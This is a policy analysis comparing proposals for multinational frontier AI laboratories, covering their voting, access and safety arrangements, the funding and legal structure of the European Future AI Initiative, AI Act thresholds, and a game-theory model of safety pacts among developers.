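A Member Representative Board would control the European laboratory. Each participating country would appoint one political representative, whose vote could depend partly on how much the country had invested. The plan leaves the formula open. If all 30 countries of the European Economic Area joined with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and the laboratory distributed half the votes equally and half in proportion to investment, a country that paid a fifth of the budget would have about 11.5% of the votes. A country that paid a thousandth of the budget would have about 1.6%, or about a seventh as many votes for paying 1/200 as much.

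The board would appoint the director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. Two panels of independent experts would help it:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and publish part of what it found.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend which research to scale up and which models to release. It would also help write the safety rules and check that staff followed them.

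The director would control neither panel, which should make their audits more honest. But both panels would only advise on scaling and release, so the politicians could approve a model that the experts considered unsafe.

Full members would vote and have access to the models in the upper security tier. Partial members would pay much less and could take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Admission criteria, which might include democracy and human rights, would be stricter for full members than for partial members. The laboratory could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to technology or expel it, for instance for sharing technology without permission.

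The plan is clearer about what a partial member may not see than about what that member must do. Any duty for the member to secure its own laboratories, or to test the models its companies develop, would have to come from admission criteria that nobody has written yet.

Access to model weights would also depend on how dangerous the model was. At first the laboratory would publish its weights, so a country that had contributed nothing would get the same model as Germany. Once a model posed too great a risk in areas such as cyberattacks or biology, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and give customers access only through its own servers. A thief could still steal a dangerous model's weights from a licensed firm.

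### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The paper raises the concern that a country relying on American or Chinese models could lose access to them. The American freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made such a loss seem more plausible.

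A member could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and might receive licensing rights and access to models in proportion to its contribution. Participation would range from founding members to research partners. The blueprint calls for fast decisions by managers under the oversight of member states, but it has no voting rule, no security duties for research partners and no procedure for stopping a training run.

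Abecassis and colleagues left much of this open so as not to pre-empt the founders. But granting access in proportion to contributions would itself be an important choice, because a country that provided a large data centre could claim a dangerous model even if its own security was poor. They also argue that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold technology from everyone else. This would help countries that need the technology, but it would also make it harder to hold back an unsafe model that several governments had paid for.

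The blueprint's cost projections start with a training run that cost about $480 million in 2025 and assume that the cost of the largest run will grow 2.4 times a year:

$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion in 2028.

The computers for such a run would cost about $20.6 billion if that cost grew by a factor of 1.9 each year from $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable and that others expect much higher figures. Their projections also leave out failed experiments and researchers' pay. Keeping up with a leading developer would cost far more than one cluster, as Anthropic's computing commitments show.

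They reply that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier with less money, and the partnership could concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than a slightly better benchmark score. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago, so it shows who might be persuaded to return but gives little indication of how many would.

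### An American-led project on the model of a fighter jet

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which appeared online in July 2025, explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. Its main analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35. Allies joined at one of three levels, which differed in how much they contributed financially, how much technology they received, whether they could bid for subcontracts, and how soon they got access.

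The AI partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The United States and its allies agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model, with a risk assessment beforehand and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they buy newer chips and train a larger model, roughly every one or two years.
4. Private and national projects join the partnership, which gets the best chips first and eventually perhaps all of them.
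5. The partnership lets rivals such as China verify some of what it is doing, but does not admit them.

The fourth phase would make participation almost compulsory. Belfield does not propose banning private training runs, but a developer would be unable to carry one out if it could not buy the chips. Perhaps four frontier projects would become one, which he acknowledges would concentrate power and could stifle other approaches.

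Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by simple majority and by votes linked to contributions, but thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects that Washington would make the decisions and only notify or consult the others. Britain or Japan could therefore pay billions and have no more formal power than the United States had while it helped build CERN's collider. They would still have some influence, because the project would need allied resources, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

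The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. People in participating countries could use the model over the internet, or a licensed company or agency in each country could receive the weights. Belfield compares the second option to sending low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would check that the licence holder had not copied the model or trained it further to make it dangerous.

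Both analogies have the same weakness, which is that anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. Norway cannot duplicate an F-35, and inspectors can count fuel rods. With weights, an inspector would have to establish that no copy existed anywhere else, which is much harder than accounting for a physical object.

### How shares become votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The research group calls the proposal work in progress. The nine proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. One or more companies would develop the models under contract.

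| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% |
| Countries that meet the project's conditions, whether or not they join | 10% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the other founders' combined shares.

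But companies and individuals would not get votes, and the draft treaty does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If they did not count, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. It would have this power whenever at least 22% of the shares had no vote, since 52 is two-thirds of 78. If the 10% reserved for cooperating countries also carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12%.

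Forethought's summary of the plan includes a rule that would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty omits this rule, although it may be the only formal check the allies have.

Forethought's proposal would give other countries influence over only a few decisions, because Forethought thinks the US government would reject anything stronger and that a larger role for allies would slow the project down. This compromise is reasonable only if the allies can win a vote on at least one of those decisions.

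Countries that neither join nor contribute money could still be "in good standing" if they refrained from cyberattacks on members and got permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). In return, they would get a share of the profits, access to some models over the internet, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

### One lawful laboratory

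*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its laboratory would be the only one in the world permitted to train advanced models. The proposed limit for training runs elsewhere was 10²⁴ FLOP, one-thousandth of Forethought's limit. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about twenty times the MAGIC limit. Signatories would make cloud companies block larger runs and would stop selling AI chips to countries that refused to cooperate.

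Many countries would accept the ban on training large models, but only carefully vetted researchers would work on the most advanced models. A country with no access to that research would therefore be bound by the same ban as one whose scientists worked in the laboratory. In return, it would receive medicines and other discoveries that the laboratory had judged safe to share. A later version of the plan in *Taking control* (2023) specifies security clearances, an isolated network and strict rules on access.

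Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to this, and they propose no voting rules. These are serious gaps for an institution with a worldwide monopoly, because its members would have no other lawful laboratory to turn to if they lost control of it.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who votes | Who gets the model | Who can stop a run | What a lower tier owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
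| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU, governments, companies | Full members | Everyone at first; later licensed firms, then only users of the laboratory's servers | Probably the director; members approve major scaling beforehand | Payment and admission criteria |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Member states, in cash or kind | Undecided | Members, perhaps by contribution | Undecided | Undecided |
| Belfield | US, allies, companies, investors | Probably nobody; the US decides | Users or licensed bodies in participating states | US government | Security and monitoring |
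| Forethought | Founders and other shareholders | Countries, by shares | Members, and partly countries in good standing | Founders | Outside countries: no large runs without permission, no attacks |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Signatories | Undecided | Signatories share approved results | The laboratory | No large training runs |

### If a test goes wrong halfway through

The largest models take months to train. A test partway through could show that a model was becoming able to design a biological weapon, and the laboratory would have to decide quickly whether to continue.

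Under the European plan, politicians would approve the scaling programme in advance but not manage it day to day. The director could presumably stop the training run. If the director carried on, the Scaling and Deployment Board could warn the politicians but not order a halt. The laboratory's safety framework could fix this by specifying test results that would stop a run automatically.

In Belfield's partnership, Washington would make the decision. An ally that disagreed could withdraw its money, but this would have little effect on a training run already under way in the United States. In a separate proposal for controlling chips, Belfield describes hardware that starts a large run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. Each ally could then veto a run before it started, when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

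Forethought makes the most direct proposal, which would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the switches could also stop a dangerous run.

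Forethought does not specify whether a founder could use a switch alone. If so, Germany, for example, might shut down the project over a trade dispute. If several founders had to act together, they might act too slowly. Half the data centres would be in the United States, whose government could try to disable the switches there. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights, so the founders would have to add them.

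### What lower tiers bring in and what they might let out

Lower tiers bring in money. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the €99.3 million that Canada contributed to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Countries that helped develop a model may also trust it more and use it sooner. Researchers would learn new techniques at the laboratory and take them home.

That last benefit is also the main danger. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading developers mostly keep their methods secret and seldom patent them. A country that left the laboratory or was expelled would no longer have any duties, but it would keep whatever its researchers had learned and could use that knowledge to train its own model.

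The European plan is meant to prevent this by keeping sensitive research inside the laboratory and giving partner institutions the rest. This works only if somebody can tell which research is sensitive. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example of why that is difficult. Suppose researchers find a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, which is easier to understand and control. That looks like safety research, and a partial member might well receive it. But a developer could apply the same method to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with signatories.

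Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests giving a small group of founders full technical access and later members only some of it. Intelsat gave all members free access to its technical information, but satellites had less military value than advanced AI is likely to have. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant adds that members could require strong security at every company the project hires and at frontier developers in their own countries. The same participant argues that some spread of technology might be good because it would keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

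Strict security could drive away the talent that lower tiers are supposed to attract. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and only the top two are meant to withstand a determined state. Belfield warns that reaching those levels could mean intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Many researchers would refuse, and the checks would be especially slow for a laboratory that depended on citizens of thirty countries. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract the same people with transparency and an ethical mission, which would be hard to offer under these conditions.

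The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a corporate alternative that separates investment from control. Anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares in an AI company, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with many more votes. A multinational laboratory could restrict access to its model weights in a similar way. Partial members could invest, share the profits and use the models on the laboratory's servers, but they would receive a copy of the weights only after accepting the same inspections as full members. This would keep finished models away from parties with fewer duties, though researchers could still take ideas home.

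### Feasibility, speed and racing

Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, but they illustrate the problem with most of these plans, which is that the leading country has the least reason to join the arrangements that would restrain it most.

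Forethought replies that the United States would gain allied money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. It adds that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. It admits that these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AI will soon be able to do nearly all human work. Belfield is more doubtful about allies acting without the United States, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. The bridge powers would also depend on the United States, since they would have to buy their chips from American companies.

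Intelsat is the best evidence that governments can move quickly. Its founders reached an interim agreement in two years, partly because they invited few countries and postponed the hardest questions. Forethought would do the same, with an interim treaty that lasts until 2045 or five years after the project develops AGI, whichever comes first. But Intelsat's members could renegotiate because they still had some bargaining power when the interim period ended. A country with a majority stake in AGI might have little reason to give up votes five years later, so allies should get their protections at the start.

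A new laboratory could also make the race worse, because the bridge powers' partnership would add a frontier developer without removing any. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to encourage caution elsewhere, because American companies would have to compete with it for researchers who want to work responsibly. That might happen, but the partnership would also be under pressure to catch up, and its blueprint has no rule that would hold it back.

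Belfield and Forethought would instead give one project a large enough lead that it could slow down without being overtaken. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable, and to get that lead it is willing to fund training runs three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. These runs would bring dangerous models sooner, so they are worth funding only if the members later use the lead to pause. Under Forethought's voting rules, the members could probably not impose a pause unless the United States agreed.

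China's reaction matters as much as the size of the lead. Belfield would keep China out because of the risk of espionage, but argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. It would be harder for a government to plan a surprise attack in secret if several allies had to agree to it, and the partnership could show China the results of some safety tests. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. This would exclude the home of the world's most important chipmaker from the founders' decisions.

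## The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint AI laboratory supported by the European Commission. The seven states will combine public computing time with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. The laboratory already has corporate backers and a planned starting date.

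Libnanews reported that the laboratory is meant for research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from a product for most investors. Its founders want to go beyond chatbots to models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science. A model of the physical world might, for example, predict how the objects on a table will move when a robot pushes one.

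### The plan that came before it

EFAI grew out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission included in its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025. France and Germany took up the idea the next month at a summit in Berlin. Their official account, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), refers only to "advancing European capabilities in frontier AI". The announcement quoted in *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), went further, promising the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". CFG is the think tank behind the much larger European blueprint.

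*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the plan had the backing of 30 leading researchers by January 2026 and was due to launch in late March. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed reinforcement learning, AI agents and world models among the initiative's early research priorities. The priorities reported in December do not include agents, but the laboratory's managers have yet to set its first programmes.

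The March date passed without a launch. In April the Commission's AI Office asked a forum of experts what Europe should do about frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office summarised findings from more than 100 experts in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts considered computing power and energy the most urgent needs and thought Europe should first make itself more attractive to private investors. Some also wanted public money for a few high-risk projects, which is roughly what EFAI offers.

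The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, about a year after the experts met.

### From the states to the researchers

The founders plan to keep the public computing time and the research in separate bodies:

1. The states set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal body that EU countries can create for a shared digital project. It pools their computing time with capacity available at the European level.
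2. The EDIC becomes a shareholder in a European non-profit company, which is the laboratory.
3. The company hires researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them.

Neither body existed at the launch. The Polish news site Eska reported that the states and the Commission were still working on the EDIC while preparations for the company continued. Each state also has to complete national procedures before it can join.

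In the meantime, an advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's managers, its first scientific priorities and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network, Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris and Piotr Sankowski, who directs Poland's IDEAS Research Institute. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity, so their employers do not get a seat. A conflict-of-interest rule is still needed, since an entrepreneur might later want computing time from the laboratory or a contract to supply it.

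This structure should protect researchers from ministers who want to pick projects, but it would also slow a government that wanted to stop one. If German officials thought a model the laboratory was training was dangerous, Germany would first have to persuade the EDIC's other members. The EDIC would then have to act as a shareholder, which usually means replacing directors rather than giving orders about a particular experiment. The training run might be over by then. The company's articles could solve this by giving the EDIC, or an independent safety officer, a direct right to suspend a run.

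### The rules for an EDIC

Decision (EU) 2022/2481, which set up the EU's Digital Decade programme, governs these consortia. At least three member states must take part. They send the Commission an application with draft statutes, and the Commission decides whether to create the consortium. In early 2024 it approved the first, an alliance for language technologies with its seat in France.

A member state must contribute money or something else of value to become a full member. One that contributes nothing can join as a non-voting observer. Other member states can join later, on fair and reasonable terms. Countries outside the EU, international organisations and private companies can also join if the statutes allow it. This rule would make it possible to bring in partners from Britain, Canada and Switzerland, as CFG had suggested. It would also let AMD, an American chipmaker and one of EFAI's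 private backers, become a bound member.

An assembly of the members adopts the budget and appoints a director. The statutes set each member's share of the votes, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much anyone else contributes. This rule protects the states well only while they agree. If seven states shared 51% of the votes equally, each would have about 7.3%. Companies with the other 49% could then win any simple-majority vote with the help of one government. EFAI's founders could prevent this by requiring a majority of the states as well as a majority of the votes, or by excluding companies.

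The Commission attends the assembly but has no vote. If a centrally managed EU programme helps pay for the project, the Commission can veto decisions that concern only what that programme funds. It is unclear whether computing time on the machines of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, would count as such funding.

If a consortium seriously breaks the rules that govern it, the Commission can ask for an explanation, propose a remedy and, if nothing changes, withdraw the decision that created the consortium, which must then close. Few of the bodies that write AI safety guidance face a comparable sanction. But nothing in the 2022 decision concerns dangerous AI models, so the sanction would help with safety only if the statutes contained safety duties.

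An EDIC is liable for its own debts. Each member is liable only up to what it has contributed, unless the statutes set a higher limit or make liability unlimited, and the EU is not liable. The company adds further protection, because shareholders do not normally pay a limited company's debts. If one of the laboratory's models caused more damage than the company could pay for, the victims would probably get nothing from the EDIC and would be even less likely to get anything from France or Germany. The founders could require the laboratory to carry insurance, which would also give an insurer a reason to examine its safety procedures.

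### What the founders have promised

The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Much of that is not cash, and the largest public contribution is still under study.

| Resource | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from private partners | About €800 million over five years | Announced as an initial commitment, in cash, computing time and engineering support |
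| Computing time from the seven states | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | Under study |
| Computing capacity from the EU | Not stated | The Commission has said it will make the allocation easier |
| Contributions from later partners | Not stated | Announcement planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

Reports differ on who committed the €800 million. Libnanews attributes it to the private partners in general and names AMD and Schwarz Digits among them. Eska attributes more than €800 million to those two companies alone. Neither gives each company's share or the amount the laboratory will receive in cash. Without a published contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the commitment is binding.

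Eight large European companies also promised at the Paris summit to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. It is unclear whether any of that work will benefit the laboratory.

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI calculations. A year has 8,760 hours, so the states are considering the equivalent of

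100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running day and night.

How useful these chips would be depends on their model and location. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, for example, uses AMD chips introduced in 2021. According to the manufacturers' specifications, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about six times as many AI training calculations per hour as one of LUMI's. If the 11,400 chips were spread across seven countries, the laboratory could run many medium-sized experiments but would struggle to train one very large model. The states have not announced which sites would provide the hours or how they would divide the burden.

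The Élysée's total of more than €1 billion is also hard to reconcile with its parts. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, five years of public computing time would be worth €1 billion, and the private contributions would bring the total to €1.8 billion. The Élysée's figure therefore probably leaves out much of the public computing time or values it well below a commercial price.

Some of these resources may not be new. Warso (2026) complains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the Commission often reaches a headline figure by repackaging money it has already committed. EFAI's public hours would come from existing or planned public machines. The hours would be valuable to the laboratory's researchers, but other scientists would have to give them up unless the machines were idle.

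EFAI's €800 million over five years averages €160 million a year. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI is therefore unlikely to overtake the leading developers by training larger models of the same kind. It has a better chance of finding a method they have neglected, which is closer to its stated purpose.

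### What AMD and Schwarz Digits can decide

AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips and would gain if the laboratory's researchers wrote software that ran well on AMD chips. Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the Schwarz Group, the German retail group that owns Lidl, sells cloud services and would gain if the researchers got used to its cloud. The Schwarz Group has also invested in Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer that Cohere bought in April 2026, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*. The group may therefore have an interest in one of the laboratory's competitors.

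Libnanews reports that the EDIC will be a shareholder in the company, but not that it will be the only one. The French term "société européenne" may mean a Societas Europaea, the EU's own form of public limited company, which normally needs at least two founding legal bodies with ties to different EU countries. If so, the EDIC would need a co-founder or would have to acquire an existing company, though it could still end up owning all the shares.

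If it did, the private partners would have no vote on the directors or the company's accounts. They could still have influence through a contract that gave them a seat on the board or a say in which projects use their money. A company that contributes chips also helps decide which software the researchers learn, and its engineers would probably see results before anyone else. The largest source of influence might be the chance that a partner would stop paying, since private partners account for most of the resources promised so far.

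Warso uses the researcher Leevi Saari's phrase "inversion of conditionality" for cases in which private financiers set conditions for the state instead of the other way round. Warso's main example is a group of investors who in 2025 pledged €150 billion for European AI on the condition that laws be simplified. Nobody has reported a similar demand by AMD or Schwarz Digits, but the example is still a good reason to publish the two companies' agreements with the laboratory. Those contracts can otherwise stay private, even though an EDIC has to make its assembly's decisions public.

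As far as the public can tell, AMD and Schwarz Digits must make their contributions to the laboratory but have taken on no safety obligations. They do not have to test models, restrict what they do with the laboratory's research or keep contributing after the five years. They are therefore unbound sponsors, unless they join the EDIC or sign stricter terms.

If AMD lost interest in 2029, perhaps because the researchers preferred another company's chips, the laboratory could sue only if AMD had signed a contract rather than made a pledge. Even then, two years of missing engineering support would be difficult to value. The states would not have to fill the gap, since their liability would be limited to their own contributions. They might offer more computing time, but that would not pay salaries. The laboratory could protect itself by getting the cash in the early years and leaving most of the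 in-kind help for later.

Governments have reasons to accept some of this risk. Without private partners, the laboratory would have public computers but perhaps too little money to hire the staff to use them. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, also values a place in the discussions about the future of European AI. A country the size of Poland might not get that place by building its own laboratory.

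### Which safety rules would apply

The founders want the laboratory to practise open science and to produce start-ups, but a start-up may have commercial reasons to keep a model secret. The launch statement does not specify licences for the results, the models or their parameters, so it is unclear what a university in Spain, which is not among the founders, could use.

Reports of the launch also mention no duty to test a model before publishing it, no security standard for model weights and no procedure for halting a training run. Before the launch, CFG had expected the initiative to do "security-sensitive and dual-use work", meaning research with civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones, and had warned that its results would attract spies. It wanted the founders to settle the security arrangements before launching.

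The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would impose some duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties.

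The laboratory could easily reach that threshold. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the researchers get 40% of that in practice. One year's public computing time would then provide

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 14 times the threshold. Even a project that received only a tenth of the hours could cross it, if it spent them on one general-purpose model.

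But the act exempts models that a developer makes only for scientific research, and most of its duties for other models apply only if they reach the market. The laboratory could therefore train a powerful model, keep it for its own experiments and have no duty under the act to protect it from theft. Releasing a model's weights publicly would normally bring it within the act, although a non-profit might argue that it was not acting commercially. A company founded to do research and funded partly by governments will often be near the edge of the act's scope. The EDIC's statutes or the company's articles should apply the act's duties to every model above the threshold, including those the laboratory never releases.

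### The conditions on EUROPA's computing time

The EU has already attached conditions to public computing time in another project. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to support one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). On June 19 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn.

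According to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026), EUROPA has to build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages, and the competition called for more than 400 billion parameters. In return, the consortium gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. AI Central reports that it also had to commit to comply with the AI Act, follow open-science principles and give the public broad access to its models.

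| | EFAI | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing time | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, under study | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year, awarded |
| Recipient | A new non-profit company | A consortium led by an existing company |
| Private resources | About €800 million, partly in kind | Include Domyn's own computing cluster |
| Compliance with the AI Act | Required where the law applies | Also a condition of the award |
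| Publication | Open science intended, licences not set | Open-source model required |
| Languages | No requirement reported | All 24 official EU languages |

AI Central says that privately funded development does not carry these obligations. That is true of the language and public access requirements, but any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to comply with the AI Act. Making compliance a condition mainly gives the EU another way to enforce a law that already applies.

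How much safety work the law requires of EUROPA depends partly on a technical choice. AI Central describes the planned model as a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token. If EUROPA trained on 15 trillion tokens and used all 400 billion parameters each time, it would need

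6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the act's threshold. With 40 billion active parameters it would need a tenth as much and fall below it. The Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, but EUROPA would not have to assume from the start that its model belonged in that class. A direct requirement in the award to test for dangerous capabilities would have avoided the problem.

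The requirement to publish the model could work against safety. If EUROPA's tests showed that the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon, the consortium would have good reason to withhold the weights, yet the award calls for an open model. The terms should make clear that the duty to reduce serious risks takes priority over the requirement to publish.

Public computing time also gives the EU only limited control. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn has a cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, which could provide about 50 million GPU-hours a year. Domyn could probably continue without EU support, though more slowly. The EU would also be reluctant to withdraw that support, because it chose only one winner and, as AI Central points out, has no fallback if EUROPA fails. Once the year of computing time ends, the EU will have no more hours to withhold.

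EFAI's founders are in a stronger position because they are considering five years of computing time rather than one and have not allocated any of it yet. They could release it a year at a time and require the laboratory to pass an outside safety review before each new allocation. This condition would bind the laboratory but not AMD or Schwarz Digits, whose duties would have to be in their own contracts.

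## How an unbound sponsor changes what the others promise

The five questions from the first section have quite different answers in the main cases.

| Case | Who pays | Who decides | Who owes what for safety | Who checks | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | The same six | Members publish guidelines and hold safety reviews | Nobody, as far as the public can tell | Members, though they commit to three years of funding |
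| AI Safety Fund | Four developers, foundations and a philanthropist | The Forum | Donors owe nothing | The Forum, for grants only | Any donor |
| Alignment Project | Governments, developers, philanthropies | UK AI Security Institute | Donors owe nothing; researchers deliver results | The institute, for grants only | Donors, once they have paid what they promised |
| NIST consortium | Members, mostly in kind | NIST | Nothing about members' own models | Nobody | Presumably any member |
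| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsors | A board made up mostly of sponsors | Nothing about sponsors' own products | Nobody | Any sponsor, without a refund |
| Planned standards authority | Undecided | Undecided | Common rules for developers | Accredited auditors | Undecided |
| White House accord | Each signatory, for its own controls | Each signatory | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company hires | Any signatory, without a penalty |
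| Anthropic's main investors | Amazon and Google | Anthropic's founders and directors | Investors owe nothing as investors | Nobody | Investors can sell; Anthropic still owes Amazon its minimum purchases |
| CERN's collider | Member states, and the US in kind | Member states | CERN reviewed the danger itself | CERN | The US, once it had delivered its share |
| Nuclear test ban commission | Signatories, including the US | Signatories, one vote each | Signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose | Monitoring stations, but no inspectors | A signatory that announces it will not join |
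| European Future AI Initiative | Seven states, AMD, Schwarz Digits and others | The laboratory's managers, under its shareholders | Nothing reported beyond EU law | The Commission, where the law applies | Private partners, after five years at the latest |

The AI funds check the researchers they pay more closely than they check their own donors. That does no harm when the donor is a foundation with no models of its own, but it matters more when a developer pays its competitors to be careful without committing to do the same.

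### Five developers and one safety measure

Suppose five developers can each adopt a safety measure, such as a long round of outside tests before every release. The measure costs the developer that adopts it 10 a year and gives every developer a benefit of 3, because an accident at one company would hurt them all. The numbers are invented.

A developer that adopts the measure alone gets 3 − 10 = −7. If all five adopt it, each gets

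5 × 3 − 10 = 5.

But a developer that skips the measure while the other four adopt it ends up with 12. Each developer is 7 better off skipping the measure, whatever the others do, so nobody adopts it and they all get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

The developers can escape it by signing a pact that takes effect only if all five join. A developer that refuses can no longer get 12, because the other four are then free to do nothing. It gets 5 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so it joins.

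A pact of four would also be worthwhile for its members, who would get 2 each, while a pact of three would leave its members with −1 each. If the pact needs only four signatures, every developer would like to be the one that stays out and collects 12. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) uses a model with similar reasoning to explain why countries often agree on a minimum number of signatories even when some of them do not intend to sign. A developer could therefore sincerely praise a pact, and even lobby for it, while planning to stay out.

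### What a sponsor can improve

A sponsor can make the measure cheaper. If a foundation paid for shared tests that cut each developer's cost from 10 to 7, every member of the five-party pact would get 8 instead of 5. If the cost fell below 3, each developer would adopt the measure on its own and the pact would be unnecessary. SecureBio's virology test lowers costs this way because developers can use it instead of writing their own.

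There is some evidence that such help attracts parties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* and found that those offering financial or technical assistance attracted noticeably more members. But much of that assistance went to poorer countries. Frontier developers can afford to run tests, but they fear the delay, which a grant does not shorten.

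Paying for monitoring may do more. Suppose the five-party pact runs year after year, ends for good as soon as anyone catches a member cheating, and each member values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. A member that cheats for a year saves 10 and loses the 3 that its own measure would have brought it, so it comes out 7 ahead. It also risks all its later gains of 5 a year, which are worth 45 today. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of detection reaches

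7 ÷ 45 ≈ 16%.

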